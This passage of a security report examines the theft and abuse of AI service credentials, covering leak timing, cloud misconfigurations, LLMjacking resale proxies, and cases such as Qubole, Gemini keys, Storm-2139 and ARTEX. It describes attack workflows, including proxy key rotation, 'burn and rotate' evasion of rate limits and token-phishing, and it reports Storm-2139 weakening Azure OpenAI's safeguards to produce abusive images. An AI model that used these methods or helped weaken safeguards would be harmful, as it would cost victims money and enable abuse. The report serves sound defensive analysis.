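A later experiment recorded a much shorter interval. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, the pseudonymous security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) describes running decoy web servers that appeared to expose their settings files, with fake Amazon credentials inside. On 29 August 2026, a machine in Tokyo collected 17 sets and within ten seconds was trying them on Amazon Bedrock, calling the cheapest of Amazon's own models. The same delay occurred on 3 September with a machine in Brussels. The program behind these visits also requested the files where AI coding tools keep their keys.

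Entro's 17 minutes start at publication and include the time it took someone to find the key, while the ten seconds start at the theft. An exposed file may sit unnoticed for some time, but once a thief requests it, its owner has almost no time to react.

The first user of a leaked key may not be a thief. A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer security monitoring service, also planted Amazon keys on GitHub and received alerts within minutes, almost all of them triggered by a single company. Keys left elsewhere went untested for days. Automated scanners, some run by security firms, evidently account for part of the fast response, so the time to first use only approximates the time to first abuse. The owner can't tell in time whether the user is a thief and has to revoke the key either way.

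### How long leaked keys keep working

Owners can take years to revoke leaked credentials. GitGuardian retested a set of credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% were still valid in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026. The share fell by only about six percentage points in that last year, so a credential that has stayed valid for a few years seems likely to stay valid for another. The set covers all kinds of credentials, and most AI services were new or did not yet exist in 2022, so the rate for AI keys could be quite different.

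Demir and colleagues traced the live keys they found back through older copies of the same websites. The keys had been public for 12 months on average, and for five years in the longest case. This method misses keys that were revoked quickly, which raises the average. It also leaves out the time that keys stayed up after the search, which lowers it. OpenAI keys had been public for less time than most, partly because the service is young.

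The researchers then e-mailed the owners, reaching about 71% of the websites they tried to warn. Within two weeks, exposures on the pages fell from 1,405 to 706. But the number of keys that still worked fell only from 1,175 to 865, and 660 still worked after almost six months. Many owners had deleted the key from the page without revoking it, so anyone who had copied it could still use it. Some keys also reappeared, probably because developers accidentally republished old code, and exposures had risen to 1,019 by the last check.

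Revoking a key is harder than deleting it from a page. The same key may be in several programs, in build systems and in a contractor's copy, and all of these stop working when the owner revokes it. Leaving the key active avoids that disruption. Wiz also says that almost half of its warnings either failed to reach the company or got no answer. Leon avoided this problem by contacting the services that had issued the most keys, which together revoked or replaced several thousand. This is probably more effective, since an issuer can shut off a key without finding the person who leaked it.

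Credentials can stay exposed in copies after they are removed from the original. After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, most skill authors removed the credentials, but more than 50 forks controlled by other people still contained them.

### Does AI development leak more than other software work?

According to GitGuardian's report, leaks of AI-service credentials grew more than twice as fast as leaks overall, and eight of the ten fastest-growing types of leaked credential belonged to AI services. But people also used these services far more in 2025, and more keys in use will mean more leaked keys even if nobody becomes less careful. GitGuardian also added many detectors for AI keys that year, which may account for some of the increase. Even after the increase, AI services made up only about 4% of all leaked credentials.

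The overall growth has a similar explanation. Leaked credentials rose by 34% in 2025, while active developers rose by 33% and public commits by 43%, so leaks per developer barely changed and leaks per commit fell slightly. Many of the developers were also beginners. GitGuardian reports that 54% of those active on GitHub made their first commit that year.

In a more direct comparison, GitGuardian found a credential in 3.2% of the commits that named the AI assistant Claude Code as co-author, against 1.5% of all public commits. But from April the Claude Code commits were about twice as long on average, which leaves little or no difference per line of code. By December their rate had fallen to 13 leaks per 1,000 commits, about the same as for people working alone. The figures are not entirely consistent, because the highest monthly rate was 31 per 1,000, slightly below the reported average for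 the year of 32 per 1,000. The comparison also doesn't correct for possible differences in experience between people who use an assistant and those who don't.

Wiz's 65% can't settle the question, because Wiz didn't search a comparable group of companies outside AI. Its researchers already believed that any company with enough GitHub activity has leaked something. Chen and colleagues found signs of AI assistance in 72% of the cases where a skill contained a credential, but they give no figure for skills without one. If most people who write skills use an AI assistant, 72% may be no higher than the usual rate.

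The evidence suggests that AI work has created more keys and new places to leave them, especially agent configuration files and debugging output that an agent can read. It remains unproven that AI developers are more careless than others. GitGuardian, Wiz, Truffle Security and Entro all sell products that find or protect leaked credentials, so they gain from alarming numbers. Demir and colleagues independently support their finding that leaked keys stay usable for a long time, but the claim about AI-assisted code has no independent support. GitGuardian's summary leads with the doubled rate for the year, although the difference had disappeared by December in its own monthly data.

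## Which misconfigurations turn an ordinary account into a way in?

A thief with a leaked key can do only what the key's account is allowed to do, which the account's owner sets in advance. Settings also determine who can get an account and how long a stolen credential keeps working. A misconfiguration leaves one of these settings looser than the owner intended or realised. It can let an attacker in even if the software has no bugs, and the server treats the access as genuine.

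Recorded Future (2026), a company that tracks attackers, lists misconfigured internet-facing services and poorly managed credentials among the common ways into cloud systems. Most of the settings involved are ordinary administrative choices.

| Setting | What it allows | Why owners leave it that way |
|---|---|---|
| Open registration | A stranger creates an account that the server accepts | Some tools allow sign-up until an administrator turns it off |
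| Default password | Anyone who has read the manual can sign in | The software works without a change |
| No MFA | A stolen password is enough | The account is older than the rule, or someone asked for an exception |
| Key without an expiry date | A key stolen years ago still works | Replacing it interrupts every program that uses it |
| Role broader than the task | One small program's credential opens much of the cloud account | Broad permissions save time at the start of a project |
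| Trust in another company's account | A thief at the supplier can enter the customer's systems | Nobody removes the trust when the contract ends |
| Permissions that grow | A harmless key becomes a sensitive one | The change happens elsewhere, without a warning |
| No login | Anyone who can reach the server can use it | The developers expected a private network |

### Open registration at Clearview AI

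Clearview AI lets police upload a photo of a person and search for matches among images the company collected from social media. In April 2020 Mossab Hussein, of the Dubai security firm SpiderSilk, found the server where Clearview kept its source code. MITRE records the case in ATLAS as AML.CS0006.

According to PromptRiskDB's *ClearviewAI Misconfiguration*, a copy of MITRE's record, a setting on Clearview AI's server allowed any visitor to register an account. Hussein could therefore sign in as a new user without stealing or guessing credentials. A quick check would have missed the problem because the server still asked for a password.

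The new account could read Clearview's private code. Biometric Update's *Server misconfiguration leaks source code for Clearview AI biometrics apps* reports that the code contained secret keys and credentials for the cloud storage buckets where Clearview kept video and copies of its finished and pre-release apps. ITPro's *Clearview AI source code exposed in major security lapse* adds that Hussein could reach Slack tokens, which might have let an intruder read staff messages.

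Besides allowing open registration, Clearview's server let new accounts read private code, and the company's developers had left working keys in that code. If Clearview had avoided either of the last two faults, a stranger who registered would have found much less.

SC Media's *Clearview AI source code, facial recognition apps, data exposed* describes the case as a cloud bucket left open. In the other accounts, the storage required credentials, and the code contained them. If they are right, a defender's scan for public buckets would probably have found nothing wrong.

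### Passwords and keys that nobody changes

Some software comes with an administrator account whose password is the same in every copy. MITRE ATT&CK lists the abuse of such default accounts as a separate form of valid-account abuse. An intruder doesn't need a leak, since the password is in the manual. The risk is highest for tools, such as dashboards or databases, that a research team installs for a short experiment and then keeps using.

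Gaps in MFA often come from exceptions. A company may require a second proof of identity on its main sign-in page but exempt a contractor's account or the remote login to one server. A password stolen by malware is then enough to log in wherever the exception applies.

A key without an expiry date is most dangerous when another company stores it. Airbyte, a service that copies data between a company's systems, holds its customers' credentials for those systems. On 16 November 2026 an attacker got in through weaknesses in Airbyte's public endpoints, the addresses where it accepts requests, and read some of those credentials. A customer could therefore have lost a key even if it had guarded its own copy perfectly. Airbyte has since replaced long-lived credentials with short-lived ones that have narrower permissions, according to its chief executive (Tricot, 2026, *What happened in our November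 cybersecurity incident*).

### Roles broader than the task

Excess permissions are hard to notice until somebody else uses the account, because a program works equally well with permissions it never uses.

Expert Insights' *Hackers Exploit AWS Identity Controls to Hijack AI Tools and GPU Resources* (2026) describes an attacker who took over a role that a company had apparently set up to connect an outside platform. The attacker used the role to create a user with administrator permissions, then copied data, ran AI services and tried to take control of expensive graphics processors. Any role that can create users and choose their permissions is in effect an administrator's role, and connecting a platform shouldn't require one.

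An attacker went from stolen credentials to administrator permissions in eight minutes, according to Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes*. Amazon replied that its services had worked as designed and that the attacker had got in through misconfigured storage buckets. The bucket settings gave the attacker a first credential, and that credential's permissions determined how far the attacker could go.

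### Trust in a supplier's account

Many suppliers of cloud software, such as Qubole, a platform for processing large amounts of data, work inside the customer's own cloud account. A customer could give the supplier an access key, but that is a long-lived credential. On Amazon Web Services, the customer usually creates a role in its own account instead and attaches a trust policy that allows the supplier's account to assume the role. When the supplier has work to do, it requests the role from Amazon and receives a temporary credential with the role's permissions.

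A trust policy stays in place until someone removes it, even though the temporary credentials issued under it expire. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026), an investigation by Wiz, reports that between 14 and 26 October 2026 somebody used credentials from Qubole's account to take on roles in the cloud environments of several Qubole customers. In most of the environments Wiz observed, the intruder's requests were the only ones from Qubole's account that month. Sentra, the data-security firm that discovered the campaign, reports in *One Stolen Vendor Key, Every Customer's Data Exposed* (2026) that many of the companies had stopped using Qubole long before.

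These customers had followed Amazon's advice and required an External ID in their trust policies. The supplier must present this code with each request, and the intruder presented the right one every time. The code is mainly meant to stop one of a supplier's customers from tricking the supplier into working on another customer's account. It does little against an intruder who has the supplier's credentials, because the supplier uses the codes in its daily work and the intruder may well find them too.

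Sentra reports that the intruder started cautiously, trying the credentials on one low-value role, looking around and copying some customer files. Then, within minutes, the intruder entered every role that trusted Qubole, taking about a second for each. The intruder read one batch of about 100 passwords and keys in seven minutes, tested some of the stolen credentials, including logins for Microsoft and Okta identity services, and in some cases downloaded entire storage buckets.

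Morrow and his co-authors found no sign that the intruder was looking for particular data. The intruder read whatever each role could read, and so would also have read any model weights or training data in those buckets.

The number of victims is uncertain. Sentra's article mentions both "more than a dozen organizations" and "dozens of Qubole customers". *Over a Dozen Organizations Hit in Qubole Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) uses the lower figure, which is safer.

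Access keys did not protect customers any better. Le Monde Informatique's *Qubole : des accès cloud oubliés exposent les entreprises au vol de données* (2026) reports that Wiz found a second campaign, from 8 to 11 October, in which intruders entered a few environments with access keys that customers had created for Qubole. Wiz could not establish a definite link between the two campaigns.

### Google keys that gained access to Gemini

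The Qubole customers had granted the access at some point, but Truffle Security reported in February 2026 that some Google API keys gave access their owners had never knowingly granted.

A website that shows a Google map includes a key that identifies the project to bill. Google told developers for years that these keys were not secret, and its instructions had them paste the key into the page. The same kind of key can also give access to Gemini, Google's family of language models.

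Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, describes how the two uses collided:

1. A developer creates a key for a map and publishes it with the page. The key is harmless at this stage.
2. Later, perhaps years later, a colleague turns on the Gemini API in the same Google Cloud project, for example to try out an idea.
3. The published key now works for Gemini as well, and Google sends no warning to the person who created it.

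This happened because a new key worked by default for every service in the project, including any that someone turned on later, unless the developer restricted it to certain services. Anyone who copied the key from the page could then run Gemini at the owner's expense, use up the owner's quota, or read files the owner had uploaded to Gemini.

Leon searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, the web archive from his earlier study, and found 2,863 live keys that Gemini accepted. The owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been on a public page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. Leon tested the keys by requesting Gemini's list of models (Willison, 2026). A successful request proves that a key works with Gemini, but the projects behind some of the keys may have had no private files to read.

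Mobile apps probably contain more such keys. PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI* cites the security firm Quokka, which examined 250,000 apps and found over 35,000 different Google keys. That count includes every kind of Google key, and the article doesn't give the number that worked with Gemini.

Leon and Google disagreed about whether this was a misconfiguration. When Leon reported it in November 2025, Google first said the behaviour was intended. Leon objected that the developers had followed Google's instructions and that the permissions had changed afterwards. He then sent examples from Google's own websites, and on 2 December Google reclassified the report as a bug. Leon's view seems right, since a developer who made a key for a map before the new service existed could have blocked that service only by limiting the key to maps in advance.

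Google closed the gap in stages. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) reports that Google began blocking dormant keys on 7 May and that the Gemini API has rejected all unrestricted keys since 19 June. By then some developers had reported large bills, including one who reported on Reddit a bill of $82,000 for 48 hours. Google also set September 2026 as the date to stop accepting old-type keys. Each new key belongs to a service account, so an administrator can control what the key may do, and by default it works only for Gemini.

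Firebase, Google's toolkit for building apps, includes a service for calling Gemini. That service now requires proof that a request comes from the genuine app, according to Firerun's *Firebase Blocks AI Logic Apps Without App Check on Nov. 2* (2026). Developers whose released apps can't yet supply the proof may postpone the change until 21 January 2027.

Permissions can grow in the same way on other clouds. A role that permits every action in an account also covers each new service the provider adds. An administrator who wrote such a role before the provider offered language models may have unintentionally given its holders permission to run them.

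### An AI gateway with access to Bedrock

An AI gateway is a server that stores a company's model keys so that they don't have to be in every app. Employees' programs send prompts to the gateway, which checks who sent them, applies spending limits and forwards them to the right model. LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway.

A gateway reduces the number of places where a key can leak, but it puts the keys together on one machine. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* points out that a single LiteLLM server can hold keys for every model provider it uses. If the server runs in the cloud, it may also have a cloud role. An intruder who can run programs on the server can usually use that role, as on a notebook machine.

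The security company Darktrace investigated an intrusion on such a machine in June 2026. KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* reprints Darktrace's report. The machine, named LiteLLM-Proxy, ran on Amazon Web Services and had a role with access to Amazon Bedrock. On 12 June it downloaded a file that appears to have contained cryptocurrency-mining software, and within minutes it was connecting repeatedly to a mining service.

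It is not certain how the intruder got in. KBI.Media's introduction says that the attacker used brute force, trying many passwords until one worked. Darktrace reports that the machine accepted remote login attempts from the whole internet and received a great many short connections that looked like password guessing. But Darktrace had no logs from the machine and could not confirm that any attempt succeeded. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) likewise calls remote login only a plausible way in. Darktrace also found no evidence that the intruder had used a known flaw in LiteLLM. The case is therefore weak evidence about how intruders enter gateways, though it does show what this intruder could have reached.

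As far as Darktrace could see, this intruder wanted only computing power. Another intruder on the same machine might have used the machine's role to run Bedrock models, or read employees' prompts if the gateway stored them. Sean Malone, security chief at BeyondTrust, told SiliconANGLE that the attack followed a pattern familiar since at least 2018. He thought the gateway mattered only because a routine intrusion had reached a machine with so many credentials and permissions.

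The next day Darktrace saw suspicious activity from a separate user account at the same customer, but could not link it to the earlier event. Somebody with the account's long-lived access key, connecting from an IP address in Vietnam, tried to list and run Bedrock models and to create a new user. The model requests failed, but Darktrace does not say why. If the account lacked permission to use Bedrock, that restriction blocked requests that the gateway's role would have allowed.

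### When there is no login at all

In the most extreme cases, a service doesn't require a credential, as with the private container registries that Trend Micro found on the internet. About 70% of them also accepted changes, according to MITRE ATLAS, so a stranger could have replaced as well as copied a company's packaged software, including any model inside it.

The ShadowRay attacks show how a missing login can lead to valid accounts elsewhere. Ray is an open-source program that divides a large computing task, such as training a model, among a cluster of machines. Users submit jobs, which are code for the cluster to run, through an API that does not check who sent them. Ray's control page is also open by default to every network the machine is connected to. Unless a firewall blocks access, anyone on the internet can run code on the cluster.

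In March 2024, researchers at the security firm Oligo reported that attackers had been doing this for months (MITRE case AML.CS0023). The first step required no account, so it was not valid-account abuse. But the clusters were running companies' real workloads, which needed credentials. The researchers found login keys for other servers, tokens for OpenAI and Hugging Face, and keys for the payment service Stripe and for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Anyone who copied these could access those servers and services as the company.

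According to MITRE's record, the researchers saw the credentials, mining software, and reverse shells, which are connections that let an outsider keep controlling a machine. The record lists draining accounts and replacing models on Hugging Face only as things attackers could have done. Some attackers probably copied the credentials, since it was easy, but the record doesn't show anyone using them.

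Anyscale, which maintains Ray, said that it left out a login by design and that Ray belongs inside a trusted network. That is a defensible way to build a research tool, but protection then depends entirely on a network setting outside Ray, which the person who starts a cluster may not control or even know about. Any credentials copied before the network is closed also keep working until the owner revokes each one.

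## What does an intruder gain by running the victim's models?

An intruder who can run models with a stolen credential gets expensive computing that the owner pays for. The intruder can use it or sell it, and a market for such stolen access has developed since 2024.

The cloud-security company Sysdig named the practice in May of that year. Sysdig's *LLMjacking* describes attackers who exploited a flaw in Laravel, a toolkit for building websites, and used the cloud credentials they found to target ten hosted language-model services. The company already recognized that such attackers could sell the access and leave the victim with the bill.

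Sysdig estimated from Amazon's prices and usage limits, rather than from an actual bill, that an attack of this kind could cost a victim over $46,000 a day. A customer could process up to 500,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) a minute with the model Claude 2, at an average of $0.016 per thousand tokens. That is $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day. Doing the same in four of Amazon's regions would cost the victim $46,080 a day.

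By September, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) put the possible cost at over $100,000 a day, because newer models were more expensive. Attackers had also begun trying to turn on models that the victim had never used, so a company could get a large bill for language models without having used one.

### The Google and Mandiant cases

Two years later, actual charges had reached the level of the earlier estimates. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November with Google's incident-response business Mandiant, draws on break-ins that Mandiant investigated during the year. The victims were financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and Asia Pacific. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the report's main figures, which are fraudulent charges above $100,000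 in a single day in some incidents and a total of $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in one case the intruder made more than 500,000 calls to models in under eight hours. Several of the victims had never activated the services that the intruders used.

The intruders worked to increase how much they could spend. Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов*, reports that UNC6993, Google's label for a group it hasn't fully identified, got in through a misconfigured service account key. The group then tried to create more API keys and turn on AI services in the victim's cloud projects, and quickly ran up over $100,000 in charges. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google on another intruder, who signed victims up to pay-as-you-go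 contracts and chose premium models. To get around per-account request limits, this intruder kept creating and deleting service accounts, a method Google calls "burn and rotate". The intruder also checked the provider's billing page to see how much the victim had been charged.

Some of the access went to a reseller called Jet Night, which advertises unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month. In one incident, it shifted almost $1 million of model costs to a single company. Google's evidence that Jet Night depends on theft is partly circumstantial, and David (2026), in *LLMjacking*, writes only that Google "believes" it runs on stolen keys. According to Heaton (2026), in *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key*, Jet Night has admitted on its public channel to outages, which Google thinks happen when victims notice the charges and revoke their keys.

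Jet Night's price supports Google's view. Jet Night would need nearly 16,700 monthly payments of $60 to cover $1 million of usage at the provider's prices. A reseller that paid for its supply could stay in business only if most subscribers hardly used the service, but people who look for unlimited access probably use it a lot.

### Collectors, checkers and resellers

Google describes a division of labour between groups that break in and groups that sell the access, and in one investigation it saw two groups coordinating this way. The work has three parts, although one group may do more than one.

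The first is collecting credentials, which is now largely automatic. Most come from the kinds of leak described earlier. The operator hrbrmstr watched through decoy servers took 53 sets of fake Amazon credentials in six days while pretending to be the web crawlers of well-known AI companies. Heaton cites a Microsoft report of an AI agent that took five minutes to go from searching for a leaked secret to copying data out of the victim's cloud key store.

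Collectors also trick people into handing over access. One group in Google's report set up a page inviting staff to join an AI users' group. The page sent them to the real provider's site to sign in and then asked them to copy a block of technical text back. The text contained a live login token, so the attackers got into their accounts without the password or MFA code.

Companies that run other developers' AI programs are valuable targets because they often store the keys those programs need. In *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) of Wiz count at least nine such platforms that disclosed incidents in October 2026, including Fireworks AI, Lightning AI and Railway. By 3 November they had added three more. They say the attacks have led to LLMjacking at scale. The three later victims had not yet said how the intruders got in, so the twelve incidents may not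 all belong to the same wave.

The second part is checking what a credential gives access to. A buyer will pay far more for a key to an account with a large spending limit than for one to an empty test account. A very small request can show that a key works, and it costs so little that the victim is unlikely to notice it on the bill.

An experiment at Stony Brook University, described by Heaton, suggests that checking a stolen key and spending its balance are often separate steps. The researchers hid working keys for Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic in 300 decoy container images on eight public registries. A bot tested one of the Amazon keys 7.86 seconds after publication. The OpenAI keys sat idle for weeks before somebody used up the whole balance in under 24 hours. The researchers think that someone checked the keys, sold them, and held them until a buyer wanted them. This explanation fits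 the pattern, but so would a single thief with a backlog of keys. Every AI key whose balance was used up had unrestricted permissions.

The third part is selling the access. Google calls the services that do this "LLM mixers". Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls them transfer stations, and many of their advertisements appear on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao. A typical request passes through one as follows:

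1. The customer pays the reseller and receives a key that works only on the reseller's own server, called a proxy.
2. The customer's program sends a prompt to the proxy with that key.
3. The proxy picks a stolen key from its pool and forwards the prompt to the real provider.
4. The provider sees a genuine key, runs the model and adds the cost to the victim's account.
5. The proxy passes the answer back and deducts the usage from the customer's credit.

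The buyer therefore never sees the stolen key. This protects the reseller, since a customer who had the key could use it directly and stop paying, or sell it to others. It also lets the proxy switch to another key when a victim revokes one, and customers notice only if the pool of keys runs low. Morin (2026) notes in *LLMjacking*, a later Sysdig article, that attackers adopted such proxies early, both to combine many accounts and to hide the credentials.

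Unit 42 found that many transfer stations run on a few open-source programs, which handle key rotation, customer billing and model selection. A company can also use the same kind of program as a legitimate gateway for its own staff.

### Why metered inference is easy to resell

Inference is convenient to steal because a reseller can deliver it over the internet in small amounts. Output from a victim's account is as good as output from the buyer's own, and many programs can switch to a reseller by changing the API address and key. The buyer doesn't need access to the victim's network or have to know who the victim is.

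The way providers charge also helps the thief. According to Unit 42, many providers don't limit how many tokens an account can consume, because a limit could interrupt a customer's work. They bill for usage at the end of the cycle, so a thief can run up charges on the victim's account before the victim receives the bill.

Before language models, intruders with stolen cloud access usually mined cryptocurrency. Mining runs up a large bill slowly because each rented machine does a fixed amount of work per hour. A model service runs on the provider's machines, and the intruder can send it as many requests in parallel as the account's limits allow. Google expects criminals to prefer LLMjacking to mining from now on.

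Many buyers are developers looking for a low price. Others can't buy from the provider because it has banned them or because they are in countries under sanctions, and Sysdig found in 2024 that sellers were serving both groups. Unit 42 adds that states could use transfer stations for distillation, as in the campaigns against Anthropic.

Buyers take risks too. The reseller can read every prompt that passes through its proxy and may search them for passwords or company secrets. It can also send requests to a cheaper model than the one it advertised, and the customer cannot reliably tell. A developer who uses a transfer station to save money may have their own keys stolen and used to supply it.

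### Storm-2139 and abusive images

Some buyers want access to a model without its owner's rules. Storm-2139, which MITRE records in ATLAS as AML.CS0057, sold this kind of access to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service.

According to Microsoft, the group scraped customers' credentials from public sources and used them to enter the accounts. It then altered the service so that its safeguards blocked less, and resold the access with detailed instructions for making forbidden content. People used it to produce sexual images of celebrities without their consent and other sexually explicit material. Microsoft divided those involved into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users, who made the images.

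The stolen accounts gave the users free computing and also helped hide their identities. Azure's records tied each request to a paying customer that had nothing to do with it, so Microsoft would have blamed the victim if it had acted on those records alone.

In December 2024, Microsoft filed suit in a federal court in Virginia against ten people it could not yet name. The court issued a restraining order and then an injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025, Microsoft amended its complaint to name four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States, whom it left unnamed to protect possible criminal investigations, and was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors.

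The seizure disrupted the service, and messages among the members helped Microsoft identify some of them. But a civil court in Virginia has little power over someone in Iran. Seizing the website also did not revoke the scraped keys, so the customers or Microsoft still had to revoke them one account at a time.

### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

The company Pillar Security described another marketplace in January 2026 and named the campaign behind it Operation Bizarre Bazaar. Pillar's decoy servers had recorded 35,000 attack sessions since December. Attackers used automated scans to find AI servers on the internet, then tested how good the access was and which models it offered. The marketplace, which advertised on Telegram and Discord, resold the access for PayPal or cryptocurrency payments.

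Pillar's decoys imitated model servers and similar endpoints left open without a login. The sessions show demand for other people's models, but they are not evidence of valid-account abuse. The marketplace may also have sold stolen keys, but such decoys could not have detected that.

Pillar's numbers are also slightly inconsistent. It reported an average of 972 attacks a day, but 35,000 sessions over the 40 days it claimed works out to 875 a day. The higher average would fit 36 days. The difference hardly matters for a defender. A larger problem is that a session can be anything from one automated probe to a long series of requests, so the total measures how busy the scanners were and can't be converted into a number of victims or an amount of money.

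Storm-2139 has a better claim to being the first LLMjacking ecosystem with clear attribution and a marketplace than the campaign to which Morin gives that label. Microsoft had described Storm-2139's resale business and named some of its alleged members almost a year earlier.

### Stolen keys that pay for further attacks

An intruder may also use a stolen key to attack someone else. Amazon found a direct case of this in autumn 2026, involving ARTEX, an open-source program in which AI agents look for ways into computer systems. Its developer said it was for authorised security tests. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) explains that ARTEX has no model of its own and relies on outside providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Somebody therefore has to pay those providers for every step its agents take.

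CJ Moses of Amazon reports that from 3 October to 5 November, ARTEX agents sent requests to servers disguised as AI services in MadPot, Amazon's worldwide network of decoys. The requests contained the agents' working memory from real attacks. An agent normally sends its notes to the model with each request because the model doesn't remember earlier requests, so whoever runs the model, in this case Amazon, can read them.

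According to Heaton's account of Amazon's report, the largest campaign in those notes stole AI keys and used them to run agents that searched for more keys. The agents concentrated on AI gateways such as LiteLLM and tried the default administrator logins. They graded each key by whether it worked and what it gave access to, and rated any key that had been public for more than 30 days as low value.

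There is evidence that leaked credentials often work for years, so the attackers may have based that last rule on an assumption that others had already found and drained any month-old AI key, whether or not its owner had revoked it. An old key still isn't safe, since a less selective thief may try it.

It is less clear how much stolen keys matter to such attacks. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sugue that protecting models and keys would spare everyone "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks". But the FBI found that attackers using ARTEX mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, partly for their low price and partly because the models showed no noticeable resistance when the attacker presented the work as a security test. An attacker who is content with a cheap model can pay for it. Stolen keys probably matter more to those who want the strongest models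 or want to run very many agents at once.

Google's investigators also saw intruders use victims' accounts for more than selling answers. One left a hidden program on a victim's system that sent its instructions to a language model and ran the commands the model returned. Google suspects that a group with alleged links to China installed open-weight models in the clouds of organisations it had broken into, SiliconANGLE reports. This would have let the group avoid the providers of commercial models, who monitor prompts for signs of misuse. An intruder like this needs the victim's graphics processors but doesn't need the victim to have a model.

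### How fast the loss grows

The loss from a stolen credential is the rate of spending multiplied by the time until someone revokes it:

loss = dollars per hour × hours until revocation

Suppose that Google's two most striking figures belong to one incident, and that an intruder spent $1 million in eight hours, or $125,000 an hour. A daily budget alert could then arrive after the whole million was gone. Billing figures also tend to lag behind actual use by some hours, so even a more frequent alert would arrive late.

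It is doubtful that the 500,000 calls and the charges of almost $1 million come from the same episode. Antipov presents them as one episode, and Heaton says that the calls supplied Jet Night. Sugue reports them separately. None of the three says that the charges built up within the eight hours.

The cost per call is also evidence against it. One million dollars for 500,000 calls is $2 each. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, the average call would have to involve 400,000 tokens, roughly the length of three novels. A coding agent that sends a long history with each request can reach that size, but that average would be unusual for a service with many customers. Unit 42 says that transfer stations can generate tens of millions of calls a day and hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees, which implies less than ten cents a call. At ten cents, the 500,000 calls would have cost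 $50,000, or $6,250 an hour. That rate comes to $150,000 a day, which is much closer to Google's other figure of over $100,000 in a day.

So $125,000 an hour is better treated as an extreme case. TechRadar says costs can reach "six digits in six minutes", which would require at least $1 million an hour. No other account of Google's report supports that figure, and in the passage Muncaster quotes, Google gives the time in hours. Even at $6,250 an hour, a victim who checks the bill once a day could lose $150,000 between checks.

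Slower theft can cost as much if nobody is monitoring usage. In March 2026 somebody stole an API key from METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, and used it for three weeks. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*, values the credits at $600,000, or about $1,200 an hour. A daily alert that somebody read and acted on would have kept the loss to around $29,000.

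The formula assumes a steady rate, but the intruders in Google's report raised theirs by creating more keys, adding accounts and choosing more expensive models. The first hour of abuse can therefore cost much less than the fifth. Spending caps, which belong with the design of access, limit the rate or the total even before anyone notices the abuse.

### Who pays

Published losses mix amounts that somebody calculated with amounts that a provider actually charged.

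| Source | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sysdig, May 2024 | Over $46,000 a day | Possible loss, from prices and usage limits |
| Sysdig, September 2024 | Over $100,000 a day | Possible loss with newer models |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026 | Over $100,000 in one day | Charges in some incidents |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026 | $1 million | Total charges at some organisations before revocation |
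| Unit 42 | Nearly $1 million | Charges before the victim discovered and stopped the abuse |
| Mascellino, on METR | $600,000 | Value of credits used in three weeks |

The charges in the table are not typical. Companies call in Mandiant or Unit 42 when something has gone badly wrong, so these firms see the worst cases, while a small company that loses $300 probably revokes the key and tells nobody. Both firms also belong to businesses that sell security products, and they may have counted some of the same incidents.

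The victim doesn't always end up paying the amount charged, but the contract normally puts the cost on the account holder. The provider did run the model for someone who presented a genuine credential. *Resource Hijacking*, an entry in Amazon's catalogue of attacks on its cloud, says that an intruder can sell access to models while the compromised account's holder is responsible for the charges. Unit 42 writes that victims have "very little recourse" to recover the money and that the cost could bankrupt a small business.

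A provider can still cancel some or all of a bill. It then bears the cost of the computing, which should be lower than the price it would have charged. Google's and Unit 42's figures don't cover how often this happens, so the victims' final losses may be well below the published charges.

METR's case shows a third possibility. Woollacott (2026), in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, notes that METR was not paying for the tokens, so the cost presumably fell on whoever had provided the credits. This may also help explain why the theft went unnoticed for weeks, because an organisation that receives no bill won't see an unexpected total.

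## When does a stolen account reach weights, training data and published models?

An intruder who resells a victim's inference needs only permission to send prompts. Copying the model, reading its training data or changing what the owner publishes requires other permissions, which many accounts lack. The table starts with the narrowest permission.

| Permission | What an intruder can do with it | Accounts that commonly hold it |
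|---|---|---|
| Query a model | Run inference at the owner's expense and study the answers | Customer-facing apps, staff with an API key |
| Read stored files | Copy weights, training data and saved conversations | Data scientists, inference servers, backup programs |
| Write to a registry or its storage | Replace or delete a model that other people will load | Release pipelines, maintainers of a model-hub page |
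| Run code on a training cluster | Use everything the machine's own account can use, and interfere with training | Researchers, automation that starts training jobs |

In April 2026, outsiders reportedly used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview regularly, with the credentials of someone at a contractor that evaluates the company's models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's environment, and there was no report that the group had copied the weights. Evaluating a model normally requires permission to query it, but not to read its files.

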